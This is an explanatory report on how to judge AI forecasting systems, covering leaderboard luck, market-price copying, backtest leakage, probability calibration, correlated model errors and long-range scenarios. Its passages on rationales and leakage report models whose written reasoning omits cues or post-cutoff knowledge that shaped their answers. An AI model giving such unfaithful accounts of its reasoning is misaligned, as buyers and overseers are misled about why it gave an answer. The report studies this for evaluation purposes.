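When hundreds of systems compete, some will rank near the top partly by luck. Paleka and colleagues explain that luck matters more when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose that in 2023 a system had to forecast American policy in 2025, and each party had an even chance of winning the presidency in 2024. An honest forecaster would average over both outcomes. A system that assumed one winner would have a 50% chance of doing very well on every question that depended on the election. With many such systems competing, the top-ranked one would probably be an overconfident system that had happened to pick the right winner.

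Trading profits raise the same problem. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, according to the Hindustan Times. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and would have attracted attention however much of it was luck. Preseen itself did not finish in the top five in the Cup.

Metaculus chooses its bot team on one set of questions and tests it against professionals on another, so luck on the qualifying questions does not help a bot in the match. The bots' exact ranking still means little. In spring, the top ten had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus could not tell which of them were better forecasters.

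Cassi's record across contests is better evidence of skill than its rank in any one of them, because luck alone rarely produces several high ranks. Besides leading the AI entries on ForecastBench, it came sixth of 173 in the spring FutureEval tournament and was fourth in the Metaculus Cup two weeks before the end.

### Copied market prices

For each market question, ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating that price. The Institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement did not mention this.

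A high correlation does not prove copying. Dominus reports that about half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will agree with the market on most of those. Still, 0.994 is unusual among the 531 sets of forecasts, of which 77 had a correlation above 0.95 and only nine had one above 0.99.

ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The leading entries use search tools and other components that the baseline models lack, so they would probably score higher than the baseline models without the price, but nobody has tested them both ways.

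Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the price it was shown. He found that 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was reliably better once he corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, two entries, Cassi and the superforecasters, were significantly better than the price. About two would be expected to pass by luck if 90 entries had no real edge in either direction.

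Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should both be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before his analysis. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less well for Cassi, which the Institute singled out for its high ranking on much the same data. Either way, the finding does not favor humans over machines, since the superforecasters also fail the corrected test. Their rationales show that they used market prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

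*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, finds that leading models added almost no information to market prices over 25 ForecastBench rounds, while the superforecasters added at least ten times as much. But the superforecasters' figure comes from a single round, and Dominus's wide interval for them shows that an estimate from that round is uncertain.

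According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times backtested an AI system on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024 and compared it with the market and with superforecasters. The AI matched the market but did not beat it. Market prices for these decisions are easy to find, and the AI's explanation for the April 2026 meeting described relying heavily on market-based trackers, which explains the result.

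Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, which ended in a cut, they put the chance of one at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's had fallen below 90%. But on a squared-error score, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by less than 0.01, and the Federal Reserve holds only about eight scheduled meetings a year, so a few decisions like this can't establish who forecasts better.

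A forecast that follows the market price adds little for a buyer, who can usually get that price for free. Where there is no market, the system has to forecast without the information that helped it on ForecastBench. Paleka and colleagues suggest that tests should measure a system's edge over the human crowd instead of its raw accuracy, which would show whether it does more than follow the market.

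### Why backtests flatter AI forecasters

Live tests are slow, so developers often run backtests, in which a system forecasts past questions as if it were some earlier date and its answers are compared with what happened. Several early claims that AI had matched human crowds came from backtests, and Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept them as conclusive. In one case, a system had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the crowd. But only the system's forecasts had been statistically corrected, and without that correction its score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. Its search tool may also have found articles written after the events.

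Training data is one source of leakage. A language model that has read about an election result can't truly forecast it, and telling the model to ignore what it has read doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some outcomes were probably in the models' training data, while others happened too late to be included. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the outcomes they had probably seen. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%. The team suspects that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of major political events harder to suppress.

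The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended past those events, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. A model with later training data may also have legitimate background knowledge of the months before an event. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) calls this effect recency and tries to separate it from leakage. But on questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so recency probably explains little of its lead.

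A buyer would not find this kind of leakage by reading a model's reasoning. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned anything from after the cutoff date, yet the instruction left them with a larger unexplained advantage than other models (0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score).

Choosing questions about events after a model's official cutoff date makes it less likely that the model already knows the answers, but it may still know some. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. It might have guessed, since in October the press had discussed a possible meeting. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

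Search tools can leak the outcome of a past question even when it isn't in the model's training data. Developers usually restrict searches to pages dated before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction on 393 past questions from Metaculus, collecting about 100 pages for each. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A language model did the grading, and its grades matched those of human graders on about three-quarters of a sample.

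One question, opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter let through a missile database that was first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Pages that leak the answer can improve a model's score greatly. On 93 questions where at least one page gave away the answer, a model had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages, which is close to guessing, and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most, which would look like real skill. The average effect across a whole backtest would be smaller, because many questions have no such page.

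Careful developers add further defences. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that filters searches by date, uses a language model to check each page for later information, limits its data tools to the right period, and blocks the websites used to resolve the questions. These measures should catch many leaks, but later events can still affect how the search engine ranks pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Every page may have been old, but the ranking seemed to reflect the pandemic. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching stored copies of the web from the right date. This keeps new text out, though a present-day search engine may still influence which stored pages come first.

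The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", written in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another.

Questions written from old news articles have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One example was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question is a clue that it happened. On one set of such questions, even simple classifiers answered more than 80% correctly.

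A backtest can make a system look more accurate than it is, even if no later information leaks into it. The Hindustan Times describes how start-ups rerun their bots on snapshots of the past, changing the instructions and data each time to see what improves the forecasts. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but some changes will help only because they happen to suit those events. The final score on the same questions will then overstate how well the system is likely to do on new ones.

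## Where does a language model's stated probability come from?

A "70%" in a language model's forecast may be a number the model wrote, the share of repeated runs in which it answered "yes", or the result of applying a formula to either. These measure different things, and a buyer can't tell from the forecast which one was used.

### Asking in words

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it produces the digits of "70%" in the same way as the rest of its answer. It can do this without having counted past cases or calculated anything.

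Alur and colleagues describe a model that was asked, as of July 2024, whether a swimming world record that had stood for 14 years would last another month. The model estimated a 0.13% chance per week of the record being broken, which implies a better than 99% chance of it lasting the month. It then mentioned upcoming competition and a possible change on Wikipedia, and lowered its final answer to 97%. Some caution was reasonable with the Paris Olympics days away, but the model did not calculate the size of the reduction.

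The wording of the request also affects the stated probability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions settled in October and November 2025, and the models saw only each question and its rules. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, ranged from 0.120 to 0.395. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate. Nel concludes that all five models were overconfident and that longer reasoning made calibration worse, since GPT-5.2 wrote by far the most text and had the largest error.

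Part of this result is probably an artefact of the prompt. It asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and for its confidence that the answer was "yes", then added that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. A model that is 95% sure of "no" should write 5 under the first instruction, but could easily write 95 under the second. The scoring assumed the first. Nel's own tables show how often the models departed from it:

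| Model | Answered "no" | Gave a number below 50 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |

GPT-5.2 almost certainly reported confidence in its own answer, so the scoring counted its most confident correct "no" answers as its worst errors. Claude mostly used the scale as intended. The ranking therefore partly reflects how the models interpreted an ambiguous instruction, so it is poor evidence that reasoning harms calibration.

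GPT-5.2 was still overconfident. It stated a confidence above 90% on 104 questions and got about 29 of them wrong, when its stated confidence implied about four errors. That gap is roughly 24 percentage points, smaller than the 62 that Nel reports.

A larger test without search tools suggests that lack of knowledge can matter more than miscalibration. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models on about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that settled after mid-2025. The models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for stating the base rate. Calibration error contributed 0.012 to the Opus model's score, equivalent to a typical gap of 11 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Removing that error would have improved the score only from 0.193 to 0.181. The model's forecasts did little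 to separate events that happened from events that didn't (resolution was 0.034).

Some systems with search tools have instead been underconfident. Alur and colleagues found that their models gave probabilities too close to 50%. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four chatbots with web search forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The outcomes each chatbot rated most likely happened more often than its stated probabilities implied, with calibration errors between 0.068 and 0.116. But favourites also did better than the betting odds implied, so a single tournament can't show that these chatbots are generally too cautious. A buyer needs a particular system's forecasting record to judge whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

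### Reading tokens and counting answers

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A developer can tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no" and calculate the forecast from the probabilities of those two words. If "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "no" has 0.36, with the rest spread over other words, the forecast is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 60%.

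The token probability of "yes" measures how likely the model is to write that word, which depends on the wording of the question and the model's training as well as on the event. Nel cites earlier research in which models' stated confidence often differed from their token probabilities. A token probability is a useful forecast only if it has been adjusted to match actual outcomes, through training or a later correction, so a buyer should ask for evidence that this was done.

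Developers can also ask the same question many times and treat the share of "yes" answers as a probability, so nine out of ten becomes 90%. This figure measures only how consistently the model gives that answer. A model that estimated a 60% chance in every run, and always answered with the more likely outcome, would answer "yes" ten times out of ten.

Averaging the stated probabilities avoids this problem. On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.1182 with a single run and 0.1140 with the average of ten. On another set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs. But averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share.

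### Correcting the number and training on outcomes

If a system's probabilities are consistently too cautious or too extreme, a developer can correct them with a formula. *Platt scaling*, in the simple version that Alur and colleagues use, raises the odds to a power a:

corrected odds = (p / (1 − p))^a

They set a to √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% then becomes 67%, 80% becomes 92%, 20% becomes 8%, and 50% stays the same. This improved the score for the average of ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They took this value of a from earlier theoretical work to avoid tailoring it to their test questions. When they instead fitted the correction to another set of past questions, the score improved to 0.1104, a little over half as large a gain.

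The correction also makes some errors larger. If it lowers a forecast from 40% to 33% and the event then happens, the corrected forecast was further from the truth. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that Platt scaling worsened the Brier score by 1.7% for a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. A correction that suits one system may therefore harm another. To interpret a corrected number, a buyer needs to know the original number, the formula, and which past questions, if any, the developer used to set it. She should also ask whether the developer has checked the correction since last changing the underlying model.

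A developer can also train the model itself on questions with known outcomes. The model produces a probability, a program computes a penalty such as the Brier score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. This should improve calibration because honest probabilities get the best expected Brier score. Rewarding only correct yes-or-no answers would not, because 51% and 99% would receive the same reward.

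Yuan and colleagues trained a small model in this way to revise another forecaster's probabilities, using questions published between March 2025 and February 2026. On questions published between May and July, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. After such training, the model states whatever probabilities tended to reduce the penalty on the training questions. A buyer therefore needs to know what those questions were about and how far ahead the forecasts were, since the calibration may not hold for other kinds of questions.

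### Forecasts that contradict each other

AI forecasters usually answer each question separately, so their answers to related questions can conflict. Suppose one gives a 45% chance that wheat will trade above €300 on a certain day and, in a separate run, a 77% chance that it won't. The two probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 122%. Someone who treated both as fair prices would pay €0.45 for a ticket worth €1 if wheat trades above €300 and €0.77 for a ticket worth €1 if it doesn't, so she would spend €1.22 to receive €1 either way.

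The wheat figures are made up, but the size of the gap is realistic. Yuan and colleagues had their GPT-5.1 forecaster estimate the probabilities of events and of their negations, which should sum to 1. The average squared gap between the sum and 1 was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. The gap was larger on questions from prediction markets (28 points) than on questions from datasets (13 points).

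Probabilities for other related questions should also be consistent. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote also wins by at least 1%, so a forecaster shouldn't give a 50% chance to winning by at least 5% and only a 40% chance to winning by at least 1%. When exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities should sum to 100%, but the GPT-5.1 forecaster's totals were typically off by about 47 percentage points.

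Consistency tests are useful because a buyer can run them without waiting for any event. A contradiction proves that at least one number is wrong, though not which one. Passing proves much less, since a system that gives 50% for every question and for its negation passes the check that the two add up to 100%. Forcing the numbers to agree can reduce accuracy. In one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, a language model without special training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

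### When several models agree

Someone who checks a forecast by asking several models may find that they mostly agree. In the World Cup study, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each searched the web about a day before every match and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. All four rated the same outcome most likely in 92% of matches.

Yet each model was right only about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy figures imply that all four were wrong together on at least 25 matches, when independent errors would have produced about one such match. (The paper lists only eight, apparently from the knockout rounds alone.) Some shared error is unavoidable, because even good forecasters get a real upset wrong. But the models also had much the same information. Their probabilities for the first-listed team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the betting odds.

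None of the four models beat the market's Brier score. The market scored 0.469, the best model 0.471 and the worst 0.483. Ding and colleagues add up the squared errors for all three possible results, so a forecast that gave each a one-third chance would score 0.667. The difference between the market and the best model is far too small to show which forecasts better. But the four agreeing models added nothing measurable to the market price, so a buyer should count their agreement as roughly one opinion.

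A narrow spread between models can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Suppose four models give a team a 54%, 55%, 55% and 56% chance of winning. The two-point spread measures only how much the models differ. It would be just as narrow if they all relied on odds that were ten points too high. A vendor that presented 54–56% as the range of uncertainty would badly understate it. Disagreement is more informative. The four chatbots split on eight matches, all of which were close to even in the betting market.

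Correlated errors limit what a vendor can gain by combining models. If n forecasters are equally accurate, their errors average zero, and each pair of errors has correlation r, then:

squared error of the average = squared error of one × (r + (1 − r)/n)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. With that correlation, averaging three models reduces the squared error by only 15%, and adding more similar models could reduce it by at most 23% in total. The paper cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasters would reduce the squared error by 53%.

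Models from one company may be even more alike. In Li, Li and Cong's test, the correlation between models' squared errors was 0.62 overall and 0.75 among the four Claude models. Numerical models also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that the combined American forecast of COVID-19 cases could have achieved a 97% improvement if the models' errors had been unbiased and independent. The actual improvement was 34%. Many of the models belonged to a few families with nearly identical errors.

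Combining models works better when they make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best combinations on Metaculus questions mixed accurate models whose predictions differed. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its predictions were less correlated with those of other leading models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned how to weight 15 models tended to favour those with independent errors (a correlation of 0.48) rather than the individually accurate ones (−0.08). With only 15 models, however, a correlation of 0.48 could be chance. A vendor that advertises a panel of models should therefore report how many models it uses and how correlated their errors are.

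### Does the rationale explain the number?

AI forecasters usually supply a written rationale, but it may not show how they arrived at the probability. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which cues in a question influenced a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning often didn't mention them. Newer models trained to reason at length did this too.

Such omissions are hard to catch in forecasts, as Li and colleagues' leakage experiment, described earlier, showed. They point out that a reader can check a mathematical argument for logical errors, whereas a forecast has no single correct line of reasoning. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also warn that an account can be coherent without being faithful.

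In the World Cup forecasts, Gemini mentioned betting odds in only 12% of its rationales, yet its probabilities followed the odds closely. The rationales don't show whether it used the odds without mentioning them or reached similar numbers from news about the teams, which bookmakers also use.

Graders can check whether a rationale supports its number. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had a language model score this on a scale of up to four points, and human graders gave similar scores on a sample of 170 predictions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 0.30 points. But a rationale can support a number without having produced it. In a system with several stages, it may not support the number the customer sees. If the rationale supports 80% and Platt scaling then changes the forecast to 92%, the rationale doesn't explain the 12 percentage points added.

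Rationales can still contain useful evidence. When Yuan and colleagues removed them from the material their trained model used to revise forecasts, the improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The rationales evidently helped the model identify which of several conflicting numbers to change, whether or not they described how those numbers arose.

A tester can find out what a forecast depends on by changing the evidence and seeing whether the forecast changes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies this kind of test to a model trained specifically for forecasting. If a rationale attributes a high wheat forecast to a drought report, a buyer can try a simple version of the test by asking the vendor to rerun the system several times without that report. If the average forecast barely changes, either the report had little influence or the system found the same news elsewhere.

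## Does accuracy on short questions carry over to long-range scenarios?

Nobody has shown that accuracy on short questions carries over to long-range scenarios. The best AI forecasters roughly match skilled humans on yes-or-no questions that settle within months. A scenario about grain in 2045 might start with an export ban that causes a shortage, follow the shortage for twenty years and end with the fall of a government. Anyone who trusts it as a forecast is assuming that the forecaster is also good at answering conditional questions, judging cause and effect, predicting decades ahead and forecasting whole sequences of events. Researchers have only started to test these skills.

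### Conditional forecasts

The earlier forecast of a 70% chance that wheat would trade above €300 if there were an export ban was conditional. Every step of a scenario after the first is also a conditional forecast, because it assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

A late-2026 Astral Codex Ten post, based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the Institute had tested AI forecasters on conditional questions. The AI forecasters did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because the models didn't fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expect gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart human. A benchmark now in preparation should give a better answer. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional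 forecasts already, though the evidence so far is a second-hand account of models that newer ones have replaced.

Testing conditional forecasts on real events is slow because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 1.5% chance, it takes about 6,700 forecasts to score 100 of them. Forecasts whose conditions have even odds would be much quicker to test, but planners tend to care about the rare conditions.

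*ForecastBench-Sim*, the Institute's simulated test, avoids the wait by using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight. The testers save a game at turn 60, change one thing in a copy, let the computer play on, and score forecasts against what happens in the copy. In one pilot they changed a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 extra gold. All nine models gained on average in both pilots, by between 0.013 and 0.062, which suggests that they made some use of the information.

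The testers also checked whether conditional wording alone affects the forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely changed when they added an empty condition (0.165 against 0.169), but rose to 0.360 when the condition was the real change of government. This suggests the model reacted to the condition's content, but not that it reacted well. The team describes these pilots as demonstrations, and the game's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, unlike real foreign ministers.

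### Cause and effect

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a minister what a policy will cause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example in which Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The estimate was about 62% with a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI models in the United States by the end of 2026, and 8% without it.

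The model's forecast made disaster nearly eight times more likely if the pause became law, but gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. According to the model's explanation, Congress would almost certainly act only after a great shock, which would also make the damage likely. A reader who took the figures alone as advice could conclude that the pause itself raises the risk.

A law with no effect at all can produce these numbers. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a shock has a 2% chance of happening. The law passes half the time after a shock and 0.5% of the time otherwise. The damage occurs 90% of the time after a shock and 7% of the time otherwise, whether or not the law passes. Then:

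P(law) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.015

P(shock, if law) = 0.01 / 0.0149 ≈ 0.67

P(damage, if law) = 0.67 × 0.90 + 0.33 × 0.07 ≈ 0.63

P(damage, if no law) = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.07 ≈ 0.08

If the law instead cut the risk by a third in every case, the chance of damage with the law would still be 42%, and a careless reader would still blame the law.

To address this, FutureSearch offers causal forecasts only when a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. It instructs its AI forecaster to imagine advising that person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, with everyone else free to react. A foundation deciding on a grant fits these conditions, but a legislature considering a pause does not, and the company says it has not fixed that example. FutureSearch's documentation, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*,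 therefore recommends conditional forecasts for how the world might turn out and causal forecasts for choices the customer controls.

The company, which sells the method, writes that it appears to work as well as a great human adviser, judging by the reasoning the company has seen. The forecaster's track record can't confirm this, because when a foundation funds a project, nobody learns what would have happened without the money. A funder could test the claim by choosing at random which borderline applications to fund and comparing the results with the forecasts.

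Another approach is to add more conditions. A bad economy might decide an election and then continue after it, so an analyst can ask about the election's effect separately for good and bad economies. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI forecaster. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, but identifies no study of how well it works. The result is a causal estimate only if the variables include every important cause shared by the policy and the outcome, and exclude the policy's own consequences. For example, an export ban affects hunger largely through grain prices, so holding those prices fixed would hide most of the effect.

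### Horizons of decades

Forecasts generally get less accurate the further ahead they look, and skill only slows the decline. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That eight-month lead is impressive, but scenarios often look decades ahead.

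There is very little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts that look decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten points to a single study of 25-year forecasts, which covers only human forecasters. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. So even for people, long-range skill on one subject is weak evidence of skill on another.

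Before the outcome of a long-range forecast is known, it can still be compared with other forecasts. Astral Codex Ten did this in its July post for a question about 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, another AI forecaster gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters with the same information and habits can all be wrong together, as the four chatbots often were in their World Cup forecasts. The ideal test would have an AI forecast modern events it knew nothing about, but the backtests showed that removing that knowledge is hard.

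Tests in simulated worlds give some idea of how quickly accuracy falls over longer time spans. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, nine models' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Their error on numerical questions grew almost fivefold.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models can be worse at forecasting growing series. They had about 30 language models forecast such series as ranges, then compared each model's accuracy with its score on a general index of AI capability. In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

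| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that grow exponentially, then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a similar drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

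More capable models were better at spotting accelerating growth, and they raised the top of their ranges to match it but left the bottom unchanged. When the growth stopped accelerating as expected, the top was far too high. For example, when forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its explanation that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

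A yes-or-no test can entirely miss poor long-range forecasting. In Freeciv, the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse on long-range numerical forecasts.

The team chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their trends had broken, which favours models that give less probability to a trend continuing. The measles result is more convincing because it covers all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962, whether or not they were severe. The team mostly gave the models unlabelled numbers, with reasoning set to a minimum, so a full AI forecaster with news searches might do better. Naming the country and start date reversed the result for COVID-19 (from −0.49 to +0.39). It made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks.

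Forecasts of AI progress have mostly underestimated its speed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have done so every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize). In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later occurred, against 24.6% from specialists. These two figures come from a secondary source, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, and are limited because they cover only advances that happened. Selecting surprises this way makes forecasters look worse and would favor someone who gave high probabilities to everything.

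The misses may be bad luck, since AI capabilities rise together and a long list of misses may amount to one big miss. Another explanation is that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusts a little, suits AI badly. The second explanation seems more likely, because forecasters who had seen several years of errors in the same direction had time to correct them. Telling an AI forecaster to adopt a fast-progress view doesn't solve the problem. Researchers at the Institute said that the forecaster then raises all its AI estimates without working out what follows from the view.

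### Why a detailed story persuades

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten such steps, it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Adding detail can make a scenario more convincing even though it lowers the chance that all of it comes true.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this in a series of experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In the best known, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. They were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction effect*.

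Another experiment tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. No analyst saw both versions, so none could notice that the longer story was rated more likely than the break alone. A minister who reads a single scenario cannot make that comparison either.

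Critics have replied that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", in which case preferring the more detailed story is not a mistake. The error rate also depends on the wording. In a question about a health survey, it fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 people fitted each description instead of what percentage did. But scenarios rarely come with counts, and a reader who mistakes a plausible scenario for a probable one overestimates its likelihood.

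An outcome can be much more likely than any single scenario that leads to it. If a grain shortage could come about in four mutually exclusive ways, each with an 11% chance, the chance of a shortage would be 44%. A ministry that dismissed each scenario as far-fetched would be badly prepared. Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, propose a format in which AI agents split an event into branching timelines, record a probability for each path, and keep a separate entry for the probability they have not yet resolved. That entry shows readers how much probability the scenarios leave out.

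### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026)'s account of a panel with Tetlock and Karger, numerical likelihoods can help whenever people must act under uncertainty, provided they update the numbers. Numbers also expose disagreements, since two advisers can both call a scenario "possible" when one means 2% and the other 40%. For very long-run questions, *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* (2025) suggests using conditional forecasts to make experts' informal models explicit, so that others can see which step they disagree about.

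In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climate researcher Stephen Schneider discussed a large set of emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel had just published without probabilities. He argued that users would assign their own probabilities, with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios.

Two of those people, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that emissions depend on choices that societies have not yet made. The century cannot be repeated to count how often each outcome occurs, so a probability would be a subjective guess that looked like a measurement. Advocates of planning for deep uncertainty add that a number can discourage preparation. A ministry that sees a scenario rated at 5% may stop thinking about it, even if the model that produced the figure left out the scenario's most likely cause.

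Many decisions don't require an exact probability. The ministry buying grain in the earlier example needed to know only whether the chance of a price spike was above 10%. If one expert says 15% and another says 60%, their estimates differ fourfold but lead to the same decision. If they say 3% and 30%, the estimates lead to different decisions, and averaging them would hide that. The ministry could instead look for a plan that works tolerably well whichever estimate is right, such as a smaller reserve with a contract to buy more.

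### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Schneider's worry came true with another set of climate scenarios. Around 2011, climate modellers adopted four common pathways for greenhouse gases so that research teams could compare results. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it reaches by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2011) described the set in *The representative concentration pathways* and warned readers not to treat any pathway as a forecast.

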